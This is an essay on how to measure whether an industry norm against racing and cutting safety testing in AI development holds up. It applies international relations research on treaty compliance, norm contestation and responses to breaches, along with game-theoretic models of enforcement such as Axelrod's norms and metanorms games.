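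Poor detection can also make a norm look healthier than it is. Between the world wars, the Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, cite historical research showing that one Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced, and that two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The historian Robert Kaufman argues that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. If he is right, an American official who counted the known violations would have thought Japan was complying better than it was.

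If observers knew the detection rate, they could divide the observed count by it to estimate the true number of breaches. Three observed breaches at 25 per cent detection imply 12 true ones, and six at 75 per cent imply 8. Observers rarely know the rate, but it is easier to judge whether it could plausibly have risen enough to explain an increase in the observed count. If the observed count has doubled and the number of opportunities is the same, the breach rate has risen unless detection has at least doubled.

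Another way to estimate the total number of breaches is the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose journalists discover 6 breaches and auditors, working independently, discover 4, with 2 on both lists. The auditors found a third of the journalists' cases, so their 4 cases are presumably about a third of all breaches, which makes about 12 in total. If the two groups depend on the same informants, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

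The formula also assumes that every reported breach is real. In the first period above, developers behaved properly on 28 occasions. If critics wrongly accused them on one in ten of these, there would be about three false reports, as many as the true ones.

Detection also depends partly on the norm. An engineer who thinks her employer has done something shameful is more likely to tell a journalist, and a manager who fears the shame is more likely to hide what happened. As the norm weakens, whistleblowers may become less interested in reporting breaches, while companies may make less effort to hide them. The first change lowers the observed count and the second raises it, and I know of no good reason to expect either effect to be larger in general.

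Recording how each breach became public is therefore useful. A company that announces a shortened test in a press release differs from one whose shortened test is leaked, even though each adds one to the count.

### Compliance with an easy rule

Even if an observer overcomes these difficulties and finds that nearly everyone complies, the rule may simply be easy to follow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument against the managerial school, scholars who had found that states generally comply with treaties although hardly anyone enforces them. The managerialists concluded that enforcement matters little, and that better ways of settling disputes, technical help and openness would do more to improve compliance.

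Downs and colleagues reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and a music teacher complains that standards will suffer. A sceptical board member counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds about equally few in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Similarly, governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to violate, so existing treaties are disproportionately ones that states find easy to keep.

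The board member needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose **depth of cooperation**, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, several well-known agreements with good compliance were shallow. The interim SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number, and SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may have mostly required cuts that polluters were already willing to make.

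Deeper agreements are more tempting to break. In a numerical example, Downs and colleagues imagine two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent. An agreement to cut them by 5 per cent holds if each country would respond to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the agreement, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

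The argument is convincing as a warning, but less so as a general finding about treaties. Measuring an agreement's depth requires guessing what states would have done without it, and Downs and colleagues admit that their proxies for this, such as the situation when states signed, are crude. They also acknowledge that some agreements, such as the missile and troop reductions at the end of the Cold War, look deep but had little enforcement. They doubt that these were as deep as they seem, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but that judgment also depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened without the agreements.

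The problem is particularly serious for AI because companies write many of their own rules. If a developer promises ten weeks of testing and does eight, then promises four weeks the next year and does four, its breaches fall from one to zero while its testing halves. Companies set their own risk thresholds under the Seoul pledge, so a perfect record of compliance with it could hide the same kind of retreat. Conversely, a developer that raises its promise from four weeks to twelve and does ten commits its first breach in the year when it tests most. A breach count is therefore informative only alongside a record of what the rule required at the time.

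### Why a norm can survive a breach

Even a perfect count of a demanding rule leaves open what a breach tells us about the norm. Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International Organization*, argued that it tells us less than political scientists usually assumed. They were writing about international regimes, the arrangements by which states coordinate their behaviour in areas such as trade or money, and they thought that scholars had borrowed the wrong idea of evidence from the natural sciences. One can reconstruct their argument in six steps:

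1. A scientific law describes what happens. A single event that the law rules out may be enough to refute it.
2. A norm concerns what actors ought to do. It may guide, inspire or justify their conduct, but it doesn't cause conduct in the way that a bullet through the heart causes death, and actors can ignore it.
3. When someone does what a norm forbids, this contradicts the prediction that nobody would do it, but not the claim that nobody ought to.
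4. Whether the violation also invalidates the norm depends on other things, including how the community judges the act and responds to it.
5. States interpret one another's conduct. Their excuses, pleas for understanding and admissions of guilt, and the way others receive them, are therefore evidence about the norm.
6. So one breach does not refute a norm, and even many breaches do not necessarily do so.

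For this reason, Kratochwil and Ruggie call norms "counterfactually valid". In their example, people who drive drunk violate the norm against drunk driving but don't refute it, and Kratochwil and Ruggie ask whether drunk driving would refute the norm even if half the population did it. Validity in this sense differs from a norm's counterfactual effect, which is how much the norm changes what people do.

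Their international example is France, which took emergency measures against imports after the unrest of May 1968. The French government asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding" and received both from the members of GATT, the main trade agreement of the time, although neither the facts nor GATT law justified the measures. Other scholars had treated the episode as a sign of cynicism and declining respect for the rules. Kratochwil and Ruggie think it shows a regime at work, because France knew it owed the others an explanation and they thought it was up to them whether to accept it.

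The French request is good evidence that the norm still mattered. The leniency of the others is harder to interpret, because they may have judged that an emergency deserved an exception, or they may not have cared much about the rule. A case in which a government took similar measures without an emergency would help to decide between these explanations.

A breach that doesn't refute a norm can still weaken it by lowering what Bicchieri called empirical expectations. And if someone claims that a norm reduces racing, not just that it exists, the breach rate is directly relevant.

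### The Nicaragua judgment

The International Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way, also in 1986. Nicaragua accused the United States of mining its waters, attacking its ports and oil installations, and supporting armed rebels. To decide the case, the Court had to establish what was required by customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice and regard as legally binding even if no treaty contains them. But states have often used force and interfered in one another's affairs, so it was not obvious that their practice supported a rule against either.

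The International Court of Justice held in paragraph 186 of its judgment that a customary rule can exist without perfect compliance. It is enough that states generally act consistently with the rule and that, when one doesn't, others generally treat its conduct as a breach, not as a sign that a new rule is replacing the old one.

The Court added that if a state seems to have broken a recognised rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception or justification within the rule, its attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the justification is valid. The United States had claimed that it was acting in collective self-defence, a recognised exception to the ban on force. The Court rejected the claim, but by making it the United States had still implied that it needed an exception.

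The Court was stricter than Kratochwil and Ruggie in two respects. It required conduct to be generally consistent with the rule, so enough breaches would matter on their own. It also insisted that states' declarations were not enough without supporting practice. A court has good reason to be strict when deciding whether a government has broken the law, and weaker evidence may be enough to show that people share an informal norm. But for AI, too, it seems sensible to check whether conduct broadly fits the norm and to judge from the response to exceptions how people view them.

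The condition about defences is especially useful. Suppose a developer cuts its testing from ten weeks to four. If its managers say that improved tools let them complete all the planned tests in four weeks, their defence accepts the norm against corner-cutting, because it assumes that cutting safety work would have been wrong. If they say that careful companies lose and that the norm is naive, they are rejecting it.

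A developer that says "our rivals left us no choice" is closer to admitting a breach than excusing it, because giving way to rivals is exactly what a norm against racing forbids. The defence could work only if the norm made an exception for developers whose rivals have already cut corners. Some people may well understand the norm that way, so anyone who states it should say whether it includes that exception before judging the excuses.

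### Could anything refute a norm?

A critic may object that this makes norms impossible to refute. Someone determined to believe in a norm against racing could say that protest at a breach shows the norm is alive, that forgiveness shows it is flexible, and that silence may only mean nobody noticed. The claim that such a norm exists would then be compatible with any record, and so worth little.

The objection is fair when the argument is used carelessly. Kratochwil and Ruggie allow that conduct alone is sometimes enough to refute a norm, but they give no threshold, and their remark that even many breaches need not matter is easy to abuse.

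The remedy is to state in advance which responses would count against the norm. Before starting a two-year study, a researcher might decide to count it as evidence against the norm if other developers, governments or employees object to fewer than half of the clear breaches they know about, or if most of the offenders offer no justification. Suppose that eight clear breaches then become public. Others object to two, and the offenders try to justify three. Both results count against the norm, and she can't dismiss them afterwards by assuming that potential critics were too busy to object. Half is an arbitrary threshold, but fixing it beforehand matters more than its exact value. A fuller scheme would record the kinds of response in more detail.

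The test also has to be one that the norm could fail. Companies have commercial reasons to criticise a rival's launch whether or not the norm still holds, so objections from people who stand to gain from the breach, such as the offending company's own investors or staff, are better evidence that it does. A voluntary admission of fault by the company is also better evidence.

### Organized hypocrisy

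Another criticism is that norms survive breaches but their survival means little. In *Sovereignty* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner calls longstanding norms that are frequently violated "organized hypocrisy". He argues that rulers throughout history have wanted above all to stay in power and have not been guided by abstract loyalty to international principles. In a later chapter, *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2011), he maintains that sovereignty became the dominant standard of appropriate political behaviour even though states often act against it after weighing the consequences.

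People sometimes take this to mean that states honour norms only in speech, though Krasner says that political leaders have usually respected at least the legal side of sovereignty. The stronger claim is still worth considering for AI. If every frontier developer denounced its rivals for cutting corners, apologised when caught doing the same, and did it again at the next launch, the norm would look strong judged by responses to breaches, even though it would be useless judged by the number of breaches.

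People can accept a norm without its restraining them much, and a record of how they respond to breaches cannot settle how much it restrains them. This is the best reason to keep counting breaches. If developers' breach rate rose from 10 per cent to 60 while they apologised as much as ever, and detection and the difficulty of the rule had not changed, it would be wrong to say that the norm was unaffected.

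Hypocrisy can still constrain people a little, because someone who has to give an excuse will avoid acts they can't excuse. A government that wants to claim self-defence needs something that looks like an attack. Similarly, a developer can't credibly say that better tools shortened its tests unless its tools have improved.

Observers can also check whether an excuse is sincere. The Court noted that a state that really believed it was acting in self-defence could be expected to report its actions to the United Nations Security Council, as the UN Charter requires. Failing to report might therefore be one sign that the state did not believe its own defence. Similarly, if a developer says an emergency forced it to skip a test, observers can ask whether it told anyone at the time and whether it ran the test afterwards.

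### When a breach becomes a precedent

Repeated breaches can also change what the norm permits. After a number of interventions in support of opposition movements abroad, the Court considered whether states had acquired a general right to intervene in this way. It said that if a state relied on a new right or an unprecedented exception, and other states shared its view in principle, this might tend to change customary law.

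The court found that the interventions had not begun to create a new rule, so they were breaches of the old one. American officials had sometimes given political reasons for intervening, such as another country's ideology or its level of armaments, but they had not claimed that these gave them a new legal right. In court the United States had relied only on self-defence.

In AI, a precedent might develop like this. A developer halves its safety testing and announces that this is acceptable whenever a rival is within a month of launching. Several others object. A few months later, a second developer does the same and cites the first. By the fifth case, nobody objects, and commentators describe halved testing as normal practice in a close contest. People may still say they oppose cutting corners, but the rule now has an exception for close contests, the situation it was meant to govern.

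This is a real objection to treating breaches as harmless. But the first breach changed the norm only because others accepted the exception and then used it. If they had rejected it each time, the five breaches would have set no precedent. An observer who wants early warning should therefore look for a second developer citing the first, and for fewer objections with each new case.

### When breaches are enough

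Kratochwil and Ruggie say that conduct alone is enough to judge by when non-compliance is "widespread, persistent, and unexcused". Each condition rules out an explanation in which the norm still holds. Widespread breaches are not the work of one rogue company or a few newcomers, and persistent ones are not a reaction to a single crisis. If nobody offers an excuse, then apparently nobody thinks one is necessary. Openness could be a fourth condition, because people who hide what they do usually expect others to object.

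Suppose that eight of nine frontier developers skip planned safety tests on 34 of 40 occasions over three years, say so in their launch announcements, and give no reason. It would take very strong evidence from elsewhere to show that the industry still had a working norm against cutting corners. If the same companies had skipped the same tests in secret, and each had produced an elaborate justification when a journalist found out, we would be much less certain that the norm had failed. Even in the extreme case, then, counting breaches is not quite enough, because someone also has to check whether the offenders offered excuses.

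## Recording how others respond to a breach

After a breach, the violator may offer excuses, rivals may object or copy the breach, customers may leave, and governments may rewrite the rules. An observer who relies on memory will tend to recall only the responses that fit her theory, so it helps to fill in the same form after every breach.

### A form for each breach

| Entry | What to write down |
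|---|---|
| Visibility | Which outsiders knew, when, and how they found out |
| Account | What the breacher said: a denial, an excuse, a claimed exception, a rejection of the norm, or nothing |
| Objections | Who objected, out of all those who knew and could have |
| Cost | What the objection cost the objector, and what it cost the breacher |
| Imitation | Whether others later did the same, and whether they cited this case |
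| Rules | Whether anyone tightened, relaxed or dropped the written rules afterwards |

Suppose a developer cuts a planned ten-week safety test to four because a rival is about to launch. If it keeps this secret for a year, outsiders can't object during that year, so their silence isn't evidence about the norm. The period for recording responses should therefore start when outsiders learn of the breach. It should also last equally long in every case, say twelve months, because otherwise there would be more time for objections to older breaches.

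Recorders need fairly fine categories for the developer's account. The developer might deny the facts and say the test ran for all ten weeks. It might admit the facts but say the six missing weeks were for performance tests, which the norm doesn't cover. It might offer an excuse, admitting that something went wrong but blaming circumstances, such as a fire in the test laboratory. Or it might reject the norm and say that nobody has to follow it.

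*Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer, 2025) distinguishes claims to a general exception from claims to an exception for one occasion only. When the United States recognised Kosovo's independence from Serbia, its ambassador to the United Nations said that it would not accept Kosovo "as a precedent for any other conflict or dispute". The United States was asking for a single exception, meant to leave the rule protecting states' territory unchanged. Similarly, a developer that shortens a test "just this once" claims a narrower exception than one that says any company may shorten tests when a rival is a month from launch. The developer's next few launches will show whether it meant to limit the exception to one occasion.

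The variety of objectors matters as well as their number. In *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, Simmons and Jo (2019) discuss a 2014 draft resolution, vetoed by Russia and China, that would have referred the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court. Its 58 sponsors made up less than a third of the UN's members, and nearly 70 per cent of them were European. Simmons and Jo compare a norm's supporters to an investment portfolio. If they all have similar interests, one shock can make them all give up the norm at once. By the same reasoning, objections from a rival developer, a regulator, an investor and the company's own engineers would be better evidence of a norm than twenty from researchers at one institute.

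The responder's losses and the developer's losses need separate entries because they can differ a great deal. A cloud company that cancels a developer's contract may lose as much as the developer does. An engineer who resigns in protest may lose her income while her employer loses very little.

Rules sometimes become stricter after a breach. Lesch describes how the UN's Committee against Torture found that two countries had broken the ban on torture. The committee's General Comment No. 2 then reinforced the ban and made clear that it is absolute. Stricter rules can be a sign that a norm is recovering, or that it is weak, since legislators may act because informal criticism has failed. The entry on rules is therefore hard to interpret without the entry on objections.

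Ideally, two people fill in the forms separately and then compare them. If they classify 45 of 50 accounts the same way, the categories are probably clear enough. If they agree on only 30, a trend in the results may be due mostly to who classified the accounts.

### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

Much of the form is meant to help determine whether people arguing about a norm disagree about what it requires or about whether anyone should obey it. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) puts this question at the centre of the study of norms.

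**Application contestation** is a dispute over whether or how an accepted norm applies to a case, as when a motorist says that the speed limit doesn't apply to ambulances. **Validity contestation** is a dispute over whether the norm should bind anyone, as when a motorist says that the state has no right to limit speed.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann regard application contestation as normal, because nobody can foresee every case when making a rule. It can even strengthen the norm. One of their examples is the "responsibility to protect", the principle that states must protect their people from atrocities such as genocide, and that other states must step in if they fail. After a cyclone struck Myanmar and its military rulers refused foreign help, France's foreign minister wanted to apply the principle. Other governments disagreed without having to deny the principle itself, and the argument made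 it clearer that the principle does not generally cover natural disasters.

The ban on commercial whaling fared worse. The International Whaling Commission passed it in 1982, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. Many of the disputes were about exemptions, and Japan worked hard to show that its hunting counted as scientific research. During the 1990s, more and more critics said the ban itself was wrong, because some species were no longer endangered and Western countries had no right to decide what others ate. In 2006, pro-whaling states passed a resolution in the commission summarising these complaints. Yet Norway and Iceland, which had resumed commercial whaling, caught only 516 minke whales between them in 2012. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann concluded that the norm had lost validity and that offenders were being shamed less, although breaches had not risen dramatically,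 so counting breaches would have missed most of this change. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

#### Testing the distinction on six norms

A later, larger study, *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), compared four present-day cases with two historical ones. The present-day cases were the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect, the whaling ban, and the duty in the ICC's statute to prosecute the gravest international crimes. The historical cases were the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy shipping. For the torture and ICC cases, the researchers analysed debates in international organisations, newspaper reports and diplomatic records.

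They found that norms were likely to weaken when challengers disputed the validity of their core claims. Norms stayed robust when challengers disputed only how they applied, unless the dispute became permanent. The reasons for decline differed between the periods. In the present-day cases, whether challengers contested validity depended on how fair they thought the procedures of international institutions were. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered.

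The ICC shows how perceived unfairness can weaken the response to a breach. In 2008, the court's prosecutor requested an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. According to *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024), the African Union first used the available channels, asking the UN Security Council to suspend the case, as the court's statute allows. The Council merely took note of the request, and a later proposal to let the General Assembly suspend cases failed to win a majority. African criticism then became more radical. Some governments called the court a tool for hunting Africans, and the African Union eventually called on its members to leave. Only Burundi left, but al-Bashir travelled abroad more than 75 times after his indictment, and few African states criticised the countries that failed to arrest him.

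Self-interest is an obvious rival explanation, at least for leaders the court was pursuing. Lesch and colleagues accept this for Sudan and Kenya but argue that it can't explain why the criticism spread to governments that faced no investigation. That seems right, though those governments may have feared being investigated later.

Six cases are too few to show how often validity contestation leads to decline. The finding is also partly true by definition, because if a norm's strength includes how widely people accept it, open rejection by some of them is already a loss of strength. A more useful claim would be the prediction that validity contestation this year will be followed by fewer objections or more breaches in later years, but the whaling case only partly supports it.

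#### Disputes that are hard to classify

Lesch and colleagues warn that application contestation can conceal a more fundamental challenge. A company could claim one exception after another until the norm forbids nothing, without ever criticizing it. The observer can check for this by asking what the norm would still forbid if everyone used the exception. If any developer could skip planned tests after a laboratory fire, the norm against cutting corners would still cover nearly every launch, but if developers could skip them whenever a rival was close, it would cover almost none of the launches that matter. The observer should therefore record the second claim as a challenge to the norm's validity, even if the company words it politely.

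Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* (2022) raises the opposite doubt. It argues that even outright rejection can help stabilise a norm's meaning, because governments that reject a norm usually explain why, and in doing so spell out what it demands. The argument is plausible as far as meaning goes, but a clearer norm is not necessarily a stronger one, because people can agree exactly on what a rule requires while feeling no obligation to follow it.

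### Whether compliance belongs in the measure

Scholars who measure norm strength mostly agree that responses to breaches matter. They disagree about whether compliance should count too.

In 1997, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro proposed judging a norm by its specificity, durability and concordance. Specificity is how well people understand what the rule requires, durability depends on how they respond when someone violates it, and concordance is how widely they endorse it in public. Legro left out how often people comply, which avoids the circular reasoning that Finnemore and Sikkink warned about.

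Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon take a view close to Legro's. Their *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) objects that scholars call norms strong or weak without an agreed measure, and defines norm strength as the extent of collective expectations related to a principled idea. By that definition, compliance can be evidence of a norm's strength but is not part of it, because people can keep expecting others to follow a norm even after many breaches.

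Other scholars give conduct a larger role. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue that erosion begins when actors break a norm and nobody punishes them. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable only if those it binds still describe breaches as breaches and compliance stays comparatively high. They don't say how high, because the level to expect differs from norm to norm.

Simmons and Jo consider the widest range of evidence, covering the beliefs, words and actions of ordinary citizens, campaign groups and rebels as well as states. In their study of international criminal law, they found that about 60 of roughly 300 rebel groups active between 1980 and 2015 had made some humanitarian commitment. They also cite a survey in which 61 per cent of Kenyans agreed that ICC prosecutions were important for fighting impunity, although their government was campaigning against the court. Someone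 who looked only at the government's statements would have missed this support. Simmons and Jo also caution against relying too much on practice, since people often break rules that they consider legitimate.

Scholars disagree partly because they have different purposes. Testing whether a norm causes restraint requires a measure of the norm's strength that doesn't use restraint as evidence, but scholars who want to know whether the norm is still effective have to consider conduct.

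The worst solution is to merge everything into one score. Suppose a researcher rates compliance and response from 0 to 10 and averages the two. A norm that people seldom break and seldom defend might get 9 and 3, while one that they often break but fiercely defend might get 3 and 9. Both would score 6, although the first could collapse as soon as the temptation to break it grows, and the second might recover once that temptation fades.

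### American interrogation after 2001

The United States' interrogation of terrorism suspects after September 2001 is a good case for testing the form, because scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from it. American interrogators used methods that officials called "enhanced interrogation", including waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning.

The interrogation methods were secret at first. In August 2002, a US Justice Department memo argued that physical pain counted as torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. The public saw the memo only after it leaked in 2004, so most governments' silence before then is not evidence of how they viewed the methods.

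American officials denied that they were torturing anyone. President George W. Bush repeatedly said things like "The United States does not torture." Pratt (2019) interviewed the CIA lawyer John Rizzo and reports in *From Norms to Normative Configurations* that defenders of the methods never called the ban illegitimate or said that torture was acceptable in their case. They said the methods were not torture, which was application contestation, at least on its face. But Stimmer notes that Bush's statements were very vague, because he never said what treatment he considered acceptable. The memo was much more specific, but it was not meant for the public. A denial is weaker evidence that officials respect a norm if they hide their reasoning than if they invite others to check it.

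The criticism came from both inside the United States and abroad. Lesch and colleagues credit the Committee against Torture with helping to contain the dispute. The harm to the United States was largely to its reputation. As Stimmer explains, a state that holds to an interpretation others reject loses credibility and opportunities to cooperate.

**Imitation and rules.** Lesch and colleagues found that no larger group of states adopted the American position and that the challenge eventually ceased. Stimmer found that the United States largely abandoned its contested interpretations once criticism intensified. In January 2009, President Barack Obama ordered interrogators to use only the methods in the army's field manual.

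#### Two readings of the denial

In 2009, Ryder McKeown described the episode as "norm regress" and wrote of the slow death of the norm against torture. In a passage that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann quote, he argued that norms "will always lose some salience just in virtue of being publicly challenged", even if their defenders later recover most of what was lost. He has a point, since officials would not have been debating how much pain the ban allowed if people had still taken it for granted. The 2016 Reuters poll on torture also suggests that many Americans no longer considered the question settled, if they ever had.

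Others see the denial as a sign that the norm still has force, because officials who thought the ban no longer mattered would not have needed euphemisms or a legal theory to get around it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that a breach of the torture ban might even strengthen the ban if the United States defends the breach as a valid exemption or other states condemn it.

The denial by itself could support either reading. If other governments had adopted the American definition, the ban would have survived in name but covered much less, and McKeown would have been right about its slow death. They didn't adopt it, and the United States later gave it up, which counts against him. The record suggests that the norm held among governments, but it doesn't refute his claim that the norm lost salience, especially within the United States. The norm also hadn't stopped interrogators from waterboarding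 prisoners.

Pratt objects that calling the interrogations a breach already takes a side, because whether they were torture was in dispute. The same objection applies to every entry on the form. Pratt thinks they were torture, but argues that scholars should not settle the matter by their choice of method. Researchers can partly meet this objection by describing the act in neutral terms ("interrogators waterboarded a prisoner"), recording who called it a breach and who didn't, and classifying it by how people understood the norm before the dispute began. A developer accused of cutting its safety tests should likewise be judged by the meaning of "safety test" in its original plan.

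### Mistakes in reading responses

#### Treating silence as consent

People may say nothing because they approve, because they are undecided, or because speaking is too risky for them. Stimmer sensibly treats a state's silence as indecision while no interpretation is prevalent, and as tacit approval once one is likely to become dominant. At that point, a state that disagrees has good reason to speak up before a precedent forms.

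The rule works less well for people who depend on the breacher. An engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and a small company may buy its computing power from the developer it would like to criticise. The observer can check whether each silent party knew of the breach, was free to object, and had objected to similar acts before. Where the answer is unclear, the observer can report a range. Suppose that one of nine developers cuts its tests, and of the other eight, three object, one approves and four say nothing. The share that disapproves is then between 3 and 7 out of 8, or about 38 to 88 per cent. Reporting this wide range is more honest than assuming that all four silent developers approved.

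#### Counting cheap condemnation as enforcement

Even a hundred critical statements may have no consequences for the breacher. Simmons and Jo acknowledge that the UN General Assembly may be mainly a forum for posturing, whereas building and running a court commits resources. An assessor should therefore check what changed after the criticism. If a customer denounces a developer for shortening its tests but renews the developer's contract the next week, the statement should be recorded as an objection, with the cost to the developer entered as zero.

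Criticism that requires little of the critic still has some value. It shows others what people think one ought to do, and where a norm is strong, a disapproving look may be enough to deter a breach. But the volume of criticism doesn't show that a breach now has serious consequences for whoever commits it.

#### Criticism aimed only at enemies

A government that condemns its rival's breach may care about the norm or may simply dislike the rival. One way to tell is to compare what the same government said when a friend did something similar. In a pair of cases that Stimmer discusses, Russia defended Serbia's territorial integrity over Kosovo, while the United States supported secession as a special case. When Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two regions that had broken away from Georgia, it invoked their right to decide their own destiny, and the United States defended Georgia's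 territorial integrity. Each government could point to differences between the cases, but neither's criticism is good evidence of a general commitment to the rule. Criticism from a state that opposed recognising all three regions, or that also criticised its own ally, would be better evidence.

In AI, one would compare what an American company says about a shortened test at a Chinese laboratory with what it says about another at its largest investor. If the company has only had the chance to criticise competitors, its consistency is unknown, and the form should record that.

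#### Forgetting what publicity teaches

Exposing a breach lets people condemn it, but the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have argued that publicity can also backfire, because states that learn how common violations are may become less willing to comply themselves. In Bicchieri's terms, their empirical expectations of compliance fall.

Suppose a newspaper reveals that six of nine frontier developers have secretly shortened their safety tests, and everyone denounces them. An assessor would record a strong response on the form. But the other three developers have now learned that they were in the minority and that their caution may have lost them customers. If two of them shorten their next tests, the exposure may have done more harm than good.

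To check whether publicizing breaches leads other developers to cut their own tests, an observer can compare what developers do in the year before a disclosure and the year after it, separating those that already knew about the breaches from those that learned of them from the news. If only the second group cut tests afterwards, publicity is a likely cause. The observer can also ask managers, before and after the disclosure, how many of their competitors they believe cut corners. If their estimate rises from two to six while their disapproval stays the same, the norm may be about to lose followers even though nobody has yet criticized it.

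## What formal models say about enforcement and racing

A developer that learns its rivals have been cutting back on testing has to decide whether to do the same, based partly on what it expects them to do next. Game theorists study such choices with small mathematical models. The models leave out almost everything about real companies, but they can help us work out when the threat of a response deters breaches and when it doesn't, and what a count of breaches would show in each case.

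### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here, cooperating means developing AI at a careful pace and defecting means racing. There are four possible payoffs:

- T, the temptation, goes to a player who races while the other holds back.
- R, the reward, goes to each player if both hold back.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player if both race.
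- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who holds back while the other races.

T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. If the two players play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get P, although both would prefer R.

Repetition can change this. The political scientist Axelrod (2000) writes that the "shadow of the future" allows even egoists to cooperate, because each can make its next move depend on the other's last one. Suppose that both players hold back until one of them races, after which both race for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. Holding back for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Racing now is worth T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as racing if

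δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If winning becomes more valuable and T rises to 9, the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75.

Suppose one pair of developers has δ = 0.6 and another has δ = 0.95. When T is 5, neither pair races, so a count of breaches is zero for both. If T rises to 9, only the first pair starts racing. The earlier count gave no warning of this, because restraint depended on how much each developer thought it would lose later by breaching, and nothing had yet tested that.

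The game is also limited as a model of norms because the only way to respond to racing is to race, so enforcement and imitation look identical. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, point out that a norm lets cooperators punish only those who defect. Without that option, they can only stop cooperating, which others may misunderstand.

### Axelrod's norms game

Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, treated punishment as a separate act. He said that a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen acting differently. This definition combines the two measures compared here.

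His simulation has 20 players. A player who defects gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 loses 1. Each of the others has the same chance of seeing the defection. This chance is set at random between 0 and 100 per cent for each opportunity to defect, and the player knows it before deciding. Anyone who sees a defection may punish it, in which case the offender loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

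Two traits determine what a player does. **Boldness** is the risk of being seen that a player will accept, so a player with a boldness of 0.3 defects whenever that risk is below 30 per cent. **Vengefulness** is the probability that a player punishes a defection it sees. After every four rounds, the program copies the most successful players twice, removes the least successful and makes a few random changes, so the traits evolve without the players calculating anything.

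Although the players don't calculate, an observer can work out when a breach pays. Suppose that each of the 19 others has a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and let V be their average vengefulness. The offender's expected loss is

19 × 0.10 × V × 9 = 17.1V

The gain is 3, so the breach pays if V is below 3/17.1, or about 0.18.

| Vengefulness | Expected punishment | Net result of a breach |
|---|---|---|
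| 0.60 | 10.3 | −7.3 |
| 0.30 | 5.1 | −2.1 |
| 0.15 | 2.6 | +0.4 |

When vengefulness falls from 0.60 to 0.30, half the protection is gone, but nobody yet gains by breaching the norm. When it halves again, breaching becomes advantageous for everyone at about the same time. Tracking how often people punished the occasional breach could have revealed the decline before a count of breaches did, since breaches rise only at the end. This is a good reason to expect responses to breaches to give earlier warning than the breaches themselves.

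The threshold depends heavily on the values assumed, though. With nine frontier developers, each would have only eight observers, and a breach would bring a net gain if vengefulness were below about 0.42. If the gain from a breach were also 10 instead of 3, it would exceed the expected loss even if everyone punished every breach they saw, because that loss would be at most 7.2. A better chance of detection would deter breaches as much as more vengefulness would.

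Axelrod found that the norm tends to collapse because punishing lowers the punisher's score. A player who leaves it to others avoids losing 2 points each time and benefits just as much from the restraint that punishment produces. Such players score higher, so the program copies them. As vengefulness declines, boldness begins to raise a player's score. Axelrod's five runs, of 100 generations each, ended in three quite different ways, but Galan and Izquierdo confirmed his conclusion with 1,000 much longer runs.

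### Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod's proposed remedy was a **metanorm**, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish a breach. For example, an AI company might refuse to work with a cloud provider that kept serving a developer known to have cut its safety tests.

In the metanorms game, players can also punish anyone they see letting a defection pass. As before, the person punished loses 9 and the punisher loses 2. Each player punishes bystanders with the same probability, V, as offenders. If each of the 18 remaining players has a 10 per cent chance of noticing, a bystander who lets a breach pass loses an average of 18 × 0.10 × V × 9, or 16.2V. This is more than the 2 lost by punishing the offender if V is above about 0.12. The calculation ignores what vengeful players lose by punishing other bystanders. The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that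 metanorms could prevent defections if the initial conditions were favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo also ran this game 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

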